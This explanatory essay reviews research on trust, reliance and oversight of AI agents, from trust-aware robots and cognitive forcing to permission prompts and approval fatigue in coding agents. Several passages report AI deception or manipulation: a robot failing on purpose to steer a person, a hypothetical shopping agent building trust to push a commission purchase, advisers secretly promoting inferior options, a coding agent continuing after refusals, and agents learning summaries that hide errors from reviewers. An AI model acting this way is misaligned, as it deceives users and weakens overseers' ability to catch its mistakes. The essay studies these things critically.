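The function S(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. The wine glass is worth 3 points if the robot succeeds and −9 if it fails, while stepping in scores 0. With *b* at 90%, the sum in brackets is 1.8, and the person lets the robot continue 86% of the time. With *b* at 60%, the sum is −1.8, and the person lets it continue 14% of the time. Trust matters more when the stakes are higher, so for a bottle, worth 1 point or 0, the same drop in *b* lowers the probability only from 71% to 65%.

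The robot therefore clears the bottles first, since people will let it handle them even if they trust it little, and leaves the glass until last. Chen and colleagues compared it with a robot that didn't account for trust and went for the glass first. They tested both with 201 people online and with 20 people working beside a real robot arm. The trust-aware robot's teams scored higher in both tests, and people stepped in to save the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often in person. The robots never failed in these tests, so the team lost points every time a person stepped in. Average trust ratings hardly differed between the two robots, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the improvement.

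Chen and colleagues then considered a robot that had a 90% chance of breaking the glass and could fail on purpose with any object. The plan that scored best began by reaching for the can to see whether the person would step in. If they did not, the robot inferred that they trusted it too much and deliberately failed to pick up the bottles, so that they would step in when it reached for the glass. This plan scored −1.36 on average, against −1.65 for a plan designed to maximise trust. Those scores come from simulated runs based on the learned model, and no person worked with a robot that failed on purpose.

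An obvious objection is that this is manipulation, since the robot can lift the bottles but pretends it can't in order to change what the person does. The deception helps the team only because Chen and colleagues gave the robot the same goal as the person. A shopping agent with a different goal from its user's could use the same planning to gain trust with a few cheap, well-chosen purchases and then recommend an expensive one that pays the agent's maker a commission.

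Chen and colleagues' robot arm could not speak, and they note that human teammates would simply tell each other what to expect. A language-model agent can say that it will probably break the glass, so it does not have this reason to fail on purpose. The method may also undermine itself, because it assumes that people will not expect the robot to deceive them. Once people learn that it sometimes fails on purpose, they can no longer infer much about its ability from a dropped bottle, and the model of how failures affect trust no longer applies.

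Clearing the bottles first is easier to defend because the person sees what the robot can do. But success with a plastic bottle is limited evidence that the robot can handle a wine glass. Chen and colleagues represent trust as a single number for the whole robot, and acknowledge that separate numbers for its different functions might be more accurate.

A milder way to act on trust is to change how the AI presents its advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes an assistant that adds a supporting explanation to its recommendation when the user's trust is low, to try to reduce under-reliance without an equal rise in over-reliance. This involves no pretence, but the assistant would still be arguing for its own advice just when the user is doubtful. The paper notes that people tend to believe plausible explanations without checking them closely.

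### Losing trust without making a mistake

Trust can also fall when an agent's work is correct. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, September 2026) studies agents that start work without being asked. In one scenario, a user taking a language class tells the agent always to get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. On day 2 the agent asks first. On day 4 it adds a session in a free slot, with the right material and a reminder, and only then tells the user.

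Thirty people read four such logs, each covering a week, and rated their trust from 1 to 5 after days 2, 4 and 7. The agent's results were correct throughout, and the only thing that varied was how much it did without asking. In some logs it acted when the user wanted to approve first, and in others it kept asking when the user had told it to go ahead.

Trust fell by 1.86 points on average when the agent stopped respecting the user's preference, and rose by 1.27 when the agent began respecting it again. In the sequence with one lapse in the middle, trust began at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43, even though participants rated the agent's final action as highly appropriate (4.71).

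This incomplete recovery of trust may be reasonable. An agent that has ignored a clear instruction once may well do so again, and one good action afterwards is weak evidence that it will not. As one participant said, "there is no guarantee it will not repeat the earlier behavior". Designers who try to restore trust to its old level as fast as possible could therefore lead users to trust the agent too much.

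Oh and colleagues found that participants objected more to an agent that acted without the approval a user wanted than to one that asked for approval unnecessarily. Participants chose between an agent that completed the work but ignored the user's preference and one that respected the preference but left something out. They chose the second agent in 68% of comparisons when the user wanted to approve each action, but in only 15% when the user had told the agent to go ahead. In the latter case, most preferred complete work from an agent that asked unnecessarily.

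The participants were students and professionals who imagined themselves as the user, and their real calendars were not affected. The example page from the survey also reminded participants of their earlier rating, which could have exaggerated the changes in their ratings. The study measured trust, not reliance, so it does not show whether people would have checked the agent's later work more carefully.

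Oh and colleagues also tested nine language models with simulated users and found that these agents more often did too little than too much. When the user had fully delegated a task, the agents ended without a valid attempt to carry it out 77% of the time. Two other language models, acting as judges, rated how much each user would trust the agent. Their ratings correlated strongly with the quality of the work (0.70) but only weakly with whether the agent had gone as far as the user wanted (0.23). A developer who relied on such judges could easily miss the kind of lapse that greatly reduced the human participants' trust in the agent.

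## How the presentation of advice affects error

The same advice can lead to different decisions depending on how it is presented. An agent can give its answer at once or wait until the person has formed a view, and it can include reasons or a confidence estimate. Designers can also change how much effort it takes to accept the advice. They care about these choices largely because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them properly.

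### Answering first, clicking or waiting

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people rarely study an AI's explanations individually and instead form a general impression of its competence. They borrowed a remedy from medicine, cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they see or accept the advice. Doctors' checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" are examples.

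The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and, for each one, had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. On a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and so suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

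Buçinca and colleagues tested three forms of cognitive forcing. In one, people answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. In another, they saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The comparison designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them also showed a confidence level whenever the AI was unsure. Some participants had no AI. The results below are for choosing which ingredient to remove.

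| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%, but people would still have done much better without the AI on the questions it got wrong. The overall score hardly changed, even though people caught more of the AI's mistakes. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, these averages imply that accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to about 67%. Cognitive forcing therefore seems to have made people reject some good advice along with the bad.

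The three forms did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a delay. Guo's reanalysis of the re-arrest experiment found mixed effects from answering first.

People found the cognitive forcing designs more complex. They also liked and trusted them a little less on average, though these differences could be due to chance. The evidence for a trade-off between liking and accuracy is mainly a correlation. People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system less. Buçinca and colleagues interpret this as a consequence of making people think harder. But people may also have liked the system less because they had caught the AI making several mistakes.

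They also used a short questionnaire on how much people enjoy demanding mental work to see who benefited. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy such work got both the ingredient and its replacement right 11% of the time with cognitive forcing, up from 2%. The others went from 3% to 6%, not a significant change. On the easier task of picking the ingredient to remove, both groups improved by similar amounts (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). The evidence for the worry that cognitive forcing mainly helps people who already like to think hard therefore depends on the measure.

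### Reasons and confidence levels

Explanations can make bad advice more persuasive, even though they are meant to help people spot it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which people answered law school test questions or judged the tone of reviews. Guo and colleagues later reanalysed the experiment with the law school questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

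Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against what they stand to gain. Their participants had to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance in difficult mazes, where tracing the route unaided takes a while but an explanation that highlights the AI's route makes a mistake easy to see. They made little difference in easy mazes, where people could already check the answer quickly.

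The two results are consistent if what matters is how hard the AI's answer is to check. A reader can check a maze solution by following the highlighted route, but highlighted words in a law school question show only what the AI paid attention to, so the reader still has to solve the problem. Similarly, a traveller can't easily check an agent's claim that a flight has "good connections". A link to the first flight's record of delays would be more useful.

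*The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which ChatGPT's explanations made people less accurate when its answer was wrong. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reviews research in which explanations increased people's reliance on a language model, while links to sources helped them reject its wrong answers. A source is easier to check than an explanation because it does not come from the model.

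According to the same review, people rely less on an answer when the model says in the first person that it is unsure. This helps people decide which answers to rely on if the model expresses doubt mostly about wrong ones. A model that hedged every answer would only lower reliance on all of them.

People can also learn from experience how far to rely on a model. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted their reliance to a language model's accuracy over a few questions. However, they learned the right answer each time, and the paper notes that such feedback may be rare in practice because people mostly ask language models about things they don't already know. The experiment gave little sign that people could pick up on subtle clues in the advice itself.

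### Questions before a yes

People working with an agent often have to judge a plan of many steps instead of a single answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on such plans in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. The 214 participants worked on writing tasks for which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered short questions about the assumptions behind the plan, a second considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

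Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing reported mental effort. Combining them with "what if" questions did not add to the benefit and may have reduced it. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so a company that chose between the two designs by asking its users would probably have picked the less effective one.

The difference may arise because mistakes in a plan tend to be in its assumptions rather than its steps. An AI can carry out every step correctly and still start from a false assumption, such as that the reader of a report already knows the background. A question about assumptions draws the person's attention to this kind of problem, while a "what if" question about one step may not reveal it. This explanation is a guess, and the "what if" question might well work better for a trip with a risky connection.

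### Do professionals do better?

Most of these participants were online workers with little at stake and no special knowledge. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The least experienced group graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists showed less automation bias, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

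Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. Seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average, but seeing more contextual information did. The radiologists also treated their own reading and the AI's prediction as independent evidence, which can make agreement between the two seem more convincing than it should.

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a shadow on the scan is four times as common in patients who have it as in those who do not. The shadow raises the odds of disease from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. If the radiologist and the AI both noticed the same shadow, the AI's agreement adds no evidence. A radiologist who counts it as separate evidence would multiply the odds by four again, to 16:9, and arrive at 64%.

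A radiologist can give the AI too little weight overall and still show automation bias by following it in cases where they shouldn't. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually assign a case to a radiologist alone or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

AI advice can help professionals with some tasks. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails reported as possible scams. Security analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were more accurate. The agent's explanations contributed to the efficiency gain, perhaps because analysts can compare them with the emails. Bono works for Microsoft, so an independent replication would be valuable.

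Knowing the subject seems to help less when advice comes with written reasons. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors over-relied on an AI less than online workers did, both overall and when the AI gave only a label. The two groups did not differ significantly when the AI added written reasons to the label.

Professionals also differ in how much they delegate to AI. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same agent on a data-science test from a company's hiring process. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output closely, so they finished less.

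### A trial with two defensible answers

Much professional work can't be checked against a known correct answer. According to *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, people usually assume that experts still make the important decisions when they hand work to an agent. An experimenter can test this assumption by choosing the agent's opinion at random. If experts decide for themselves, the option the agent favours should make little difference to their decisions.

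*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a randomized trial of this kind. Fifty analysts trained in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. Their task was to evaluate a fictional farming cooperative's advisory service and recommend whether to expand or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% but did not define productivity.

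Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the five decisions that each analyst faced:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare levels, with statistical adjustment | Compare changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | Those enrolled in the service | All members |
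| How to weight farms | Equally | By production |
| What to recommend | Roll the service out | Discontinue it |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts did not know about the coin flip or the instructions.

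On the first four decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. An effect this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with 50 people.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, reports that the agent stated its preference before the analyst took a position in 77% of decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed with them.

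The result for the final recommendation was weaker. The agent's preference shifted it by 17 points (p = 0.069), meaning a difference at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if the agent had no effect. By the usual 5% standard, the trial did not show that the agent changed the final recommendation by arguing for one.

The agent could still have influenced the recommendation through the earlier steps. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese article on the trial, each analytical choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, about as much as the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis of the analysts who recommended either a rollout or an end to the service, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the coin flips for the first four decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation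 would have been right 61% of the time. An analyst who resisted the agent's advice at the end might therefore have been relying on an estimate that the agent had already shaped. As in the flight example, early choices limit later ones.

Afterwards, most analysts correctly remembered what they had decided, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

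That last figure is easy to overinterpret, because people who justify a decision usually give their reasons, not where they first heard them. An analyst who learned the same argument from a textbook might not have mentioned the textbook either. Still, a manager who read these explanations would not have known how much of the analysis came from the agent.

### How far to trust the trial

Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result. The late registration hardly matters for a 72-point effect, but it is another reason for caution about the borderline effects. The 82% figure was not among the registered estimates.

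The trial also used a single task with artificial data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming. They may have deferred less in a field they knew well. Nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. The trial had no group with a human adviser, so it is unclear whether an equally articulate colleague would have been just as persuasive.

Real agents have preferences even without secret instructions to take sides. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Assigning sides at random made the agent's influence visible. In ordinary use, most analysts would get the same advice, so their agreement would not show whether they had thought it through.

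The agent seems to have been useful in other respects. Another 11 analysts did the task without AI. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), also a Chinese report, gives these figures for the two groups:

| | With the agent | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysts | 50 | 11 |
| Analyses with serious flaws in method or code | 6% | 55% |
| Median time | 65 minutes | 90 minutes |

Such a large difference in flaws is probably not due to chance, but the agent may not have caused it either. The 11 analysts who worked without AI chose to do so, and they may have differed from the others in skill, habits or approach to the task. The agent quite plausibly prevented many coding mistakes, but finding out how many would require a trial that randomly assigns people to work with or without it.

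### Is it an error to follow a good argument?

Herdağdelen and colleagues note that researchers who study over-reliance normally assume that one answer is right. Neither option was wrong in any of the trial's four decisions, so by that standard the analysts made no errors, however often they agreed with the agent.

The analysts' behaviour is also easy to defend. If two methods are equally good, an analyst loses nothing by using the one a capable assistant suggests, and agonising over the choice would waste time. The agent made an honest case, and experts should change their minds when they hear a good argument.

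The agent would have argued just as readily for the other option if the coin had landed differently. An analyst who heard a good case for yield per hectare learned something about that measure, but needed to hear the case for yield per unit of cost before concluding that yield per hectare was better. KIberblick quotes the researchers, who described the agent's influence as "making the case for only one option". The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently, and analysts often did not ask.

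Two options can also both be sound in general while only one suits the client. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets. The agent finds a correct price but assumes that all the children live in the state, so the teacher has to pay a surcharge at the door. Similarly, if the farming board cares about profit, yield per hectare could be a poor measure however well the agent defends it. The analyst could have asked the board what it meant by productivity, or at least told it that the answer depended on the definition.

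Any error therefore lies mostly in the report to the board. An analyst who writes "the service raises productivity by 5%" omits that another reasonable analysis might have put the gain below the threshold. The omission would be just as misleading if the analyst had chosen the method without help, but the agent makes it more likely because it lets the analyst make four such choices without noticing.

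People are also easy to steer when one option is worse than the others. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which 233 people discussed personal and financial decisions with an AI adviser. Some advisers secretly aimed to promote an inferior option, and they shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios. More than three-quarters of participants still called these advisers helpful. The agent in Anthropic's trial was honest, but there is little reason to think the analysts would have questioned a dishonest one much more closely.

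### Asking first, or arguing both sides

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask for the expert's view before giving its own, or make the best case for each option. Their trial tested neither approach, but some of its results are relevant to both.

Asking analysts for their view before the agent gives its advice should help the many who had not formed one by that point. It would probably not be enough, since analysts who had already taken a side still gave it up 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. A view that someone forms only because they were asked may be even weaker.

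Pressing people for a view can also do harm. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Harari, 2026) examined 17,930 turns of conversation with a career adviser running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. When people hesitated over a decision, the agent asked again, and those it pressed most ended up the most doubtful about their plans. This is a correlation, and people who were already doubtful may have hesitated more and so been asked more often. A sensible agent would ask once and accept "I don't know" as an answer.

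Arguing both sides addresses what went wrong in the trial more directly. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran the closest test so far. Their 48 participants stated their belief about a data analysis question, saw results from an agent's analysis, and then stated their belief again. Some saw a single analysis with an extreme result, while others saw several reasonable analyses with different results.

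Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured deference by the weight that people gave to the advice:

weight of advice = (final belief − first belief) / (advice − first belief).

A person who expects a gain of 2%, sees an analysis that estimates 10%, and ends up at 8% has given the advice a weight of 6/8, or 0.75. Researchers can use this measure without knowing the right answer, as long as they have reason to think the advice is extreme. People who saw several analyses gave the extreme result less weight, and their final beliefs were closer to the middle of the range. They also found the task more demanding. Showing nine analyses instead of three added little benefit.

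When asked what they would try next, participants rarely proposed a different analytical choice. Analysts in the Anthropic trial similarly failed to ask about alternatives. These findings suggest that showing a few alternatives by default would help more than a button marked "show other options".

As a remedy that people can use now, Turner suggests putting standing instructions in a file that the agent reads before it starts work. These would tell it to point out each judgement call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. However, the agent may not follow them. Harari found that the career adviser obeyed rules that were easy to check, such as a limit on the length of its replies, but almost never challenged people, although its instructions told it to do so gently. Newer models may be better at this, but users can't easily notice when an agent fails to challenge them,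 so it is safer to ask for something visible, such as a table with both options and the best argument for each.

For data analysis, an agent could go further and run the alternatives. Four decisions with two options each give 16 combinations, which would be tedious for a person to run but may take an agent only a few minutes. If the service clears the board's threshold in 15 of them, it hardly matters whose preferences settled the method, but if it does so in only eight, the board needs to know that before it decides.

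## Approving an agent's actions one by one

In the trial of expert judgement, analysts could discuss each choice with their agent. Agents that work on a person's files or accounts often ask for consent in a more limited way, through a permission prompt, which is a request to approve one action before the agent takes it.

### From request to approval

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug. When the agent is about to run the project's tests, the program pauses and shows a prompt. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the prompt contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command (`npm test`) and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The developer can answer yes, answer yes and stop similar prompts, hand such decisions to an automated check, or answer no. Many commands that only read files run without a prompt.

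When the agent asks to run `npm test`, a plain yes covers one run. Choosing "Don't ask again" saves a rule that lets the agent run `npm test`, with anything added after it, in every future session on the project. The rule matches the words of the command, but what the command does depends on the project's test script, which may change.

The scope of a refusal can also be unclear. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which stopped asking but carried on with the task. The interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the limits they had meant to set. For example, if a developer refuses to let an agent open a file of passwords, the agent may not know whether it can look for a password elsewhere.

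The prompt also leaves out most of the action's effects. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. Similarly, the traveller who approved the cheap flight saw the fare but not the risk of a delay.

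Approval can also shift blame to users. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures that others helped cause. After an accident, the record shows that a person approved the action, even if they couldn't have foreseen the damage from the approval prompt.

### What people approve

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans, replacing most permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users had been approving 97% of prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts turned off.

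The 97% approval rate does not prove that people were careless, since most commands are safe. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all commands. To measure how often people approve dangerous commands, researchers need to know which commands are dangerous.

Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited by a research company, to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. They stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check stopped 89% of the same commands.

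| | Check stopped it | Check let it through | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the person to the check would have stopped six more commands, raising the total from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). The testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the check also stopped, but only 5% of those it let through. Perhaps the commands that got past the check also looked less alarming to people.

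However, these people were answering a long series of prompts, so the result does not show how much they would add if they saw only a few commands a day.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The likely reason is approval fatigue, a decline in attention from answering many permission prompts. Some of the drop could also come from differences between testers, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Fatigue cannot explain all the mistakes, because testers approved more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands even early on.

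Developers describe themselves as more careful than this. In Salerno's survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skim them, and 21% approve by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading everything defeats the point of a fast agent "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Anthropic was studying its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that can work longer without stopping. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command than a developer with a real database. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

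Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

The software developer Simon Willison accepts that the check is better than constant approval, but he points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), a blog post about the announcement, that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

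### Do people read plans more closely?

Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more often. That is plausible, since developers see plans before the work starts and see far fewer plans than commands.

But a plan also gives people more to disagree with than a request for a single action, such as running the tests. Even if every step is safe, a developer may send the plan back because they want a smaller change or prefer a different software library.

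Suppose people object to any single step 3% of the time, whether they see it in a prompt or in a plan, and that these objections are independent. They would then object to at least one step of a 16-step plan 39% of the time (1 − 0.97^16). The whole difference could therefore arise even if people read the steps in a plan no more closely than they read individual prompts.

An experimenter could test whether people catch dangerous plans by planting a dangerous step in a plan and counting how many people notice it. Without such a test, the 39% shows only that people are willing to send plans back, which is useful for co-planning.

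### Why rare dangers are hard to catch

Even an attentive reviewer would struggle if dangerous actions were rare enough. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a careful reviewer suspects 90% of the dangerous actions and 2% of the safe ones. Over 10,000 approval prompts, she will suspect 9 of the 10 dangerous actions and about 200 safe ones, so only about 4% of her suspicions will be right. At ten seconds a prompt, she will spend about 28 hours reading, or roughly three hours for each dangerous action she spots.

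Investigating every suspicion may still be worthwhile. With a 4% chance of danger, it is worthwhile if the damage would outweigh the effort of investigating by more than about 25 to 1. But nearly every time she investigates, she will find nothing wrong, and she may well start to give the agent the benefit of the doubt. A break would not help with this, because she has learned it from experience.

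People also approve many unwanted actions when such actions are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day that included a trip to the airport. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to decide whether to allow each action blocked 60% of the ones that went too far.

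That is much better than the testers in Anthropic's study did, but the two results are hard to compare. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and had plenty of chances to notice the agent overreaching. Some of their approvals may also not have been mistakes. For example, 88% of this group approved the agent's unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would be glad of.

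### When supervising wears down skill

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Long use of agents, they say, weakens the abilities people need to supervise them, which does more lasting damage than fatigue.

The idea goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial control. When a machine runs a plant, the operator's job is to watch it and take over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill, and working out what went wrong requires an understanding of the process. But physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert operator who has spent years watching the machine may have lost that expertise by the time they have to take over, which is when it matters most.

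Mitchell and colleagues argue that a developer whose agent writes the code gets less practice at writing and debugging it. She becomes less familiar with the code she has to review and relies more on shortcuts, such as trusting a plan because it is fluently written. Newcomers may never acquire these skills.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. If an AI company treats approvals as a sign of good work and trains its agent on them, tired reviewers will reward whatever is easy to approve. The agent could then learn to produce confident, simple summaries that make mistakes harder to find.

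Some evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Communications of the ACM describes a 2025 study of doctors who routinely used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they detected precancerous lesions at a rate of 22.4%, down from 28.4% before they started using AI. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. It also measured how well doctors found lesions themselves, not how well they checked an AI's findings.

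There is less evidence on people who approve an agent's actions. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on research into essay writing with chatbots and on developers' own accounts of losing concentration. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study only weakly supports their argument, because people do not lose expertise within a single session.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a longer plan is under way. This explains why supervising an agent is harder, but not why people could not get better at it with practice. People may also retain some of the knowledge they need. A developer who has not written code for a year may struggle to follow a complicated command but will still know which database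 the company cannot afford to lose.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI and rotate between tasks to preserve their skills. They also suggest planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Reviewers would then see errors more often and get feedback that they otherwise seldom get. This is also a form of workplace surveillance, as they acknowledge, and an employer could use the results to judge people's performance.

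### Fewer prompts, sorted by what is at stake

If people get too many approval prompts, the obvious remedy is to send fewer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a model of reviewers who tire to show that asking them to approve every action can be less safe than asking less often. But it is hard to decide which actions people should still see.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely inspect or control. In some products, though, the need for approval depends on the action. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can work freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and ask for approval before leaving it or using the network. Claude Code requires approval for some deletions in critical locations, whatever rules the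 user has saved.

A fuller system would consider both how much damage an action could do and how easily someone could undo it:

| Action | If it goes wrong | Possible treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Editing a file that has a saved earlier version | The developer restores the old version | Let it run, and show all the edits together at the end |
| Deleting temporary files | The program creates them again | Let it run, and keep a record |
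| Changing the settings of a live website | Customers have problems until someone reverses the change | Ask first, and show how to reverse it |
| Deleting a database that has no backup | The data are gone for good | Ask separately, and list what would be lost |

Sorting actions by type is not enough, because the second and fourth rows are both deletions. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a prompt say whether the user can undo the action, and how. Developers already sort requests informally, since 77% of those surveyed said they look more carefully at those to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

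Almost all respondents (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access, which changes nothing on the computer. But if an agent reads a password and passes it on, nobody can undo the leak. Perhaps for this reason, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

Sorting would make the careful reviewer's job much more manageable. Suppose it cut her 10,000 prompts to 200 and kept 9 of the 10 dangerous actions. About one prompt in 22 would then be dangerous, and she could spend two minutes on each prompt and finish in under seven hours instead of 28. The tenth dangerous action would run without her seeing it, so her safety would depend on how well the system sorts.

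Cutting out harmless prompts did not by itself improve people's decisions about the rest in Yan's experiment. For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the participant. These participants blocked 54% of the overreaching actions, no more than the people who saw all 18 actions. The simulated day may have been too short for fatigue to matter.

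A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could let the agent go ahead, make it ask first or forbid the action, and the group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They blocked only about 40% of the overreach, mostly because they said yes when the agent asked. The experiment does not show why they approved so much, though they may have felt that the rules had already protected them. They reported feeling about as much in control as the other groups.

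### Information that does not come from the agent

Passi and Singh argue that a person can intervene effectively only if they understand what the agent can do, can see what it is doing, and have real control over it. An approval button provides only a little control. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires more for high-risk systems. The people overseeing them must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, and override its output. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the date when these requirements start to apply to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act.

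Better explanations from the agent would help only up to a point, because they can repeat the mistake behind the action. If an agent wrongly believes that a folder contains only temporary files, it will describe deleting the folder as a clean-up. Mitchell and colleagues say that keeping a person in the loop works only if that person can "independently see into the loop". For a deletion, the approval prompt could include a file list read directly from the disk, with the date of each file's last backup.

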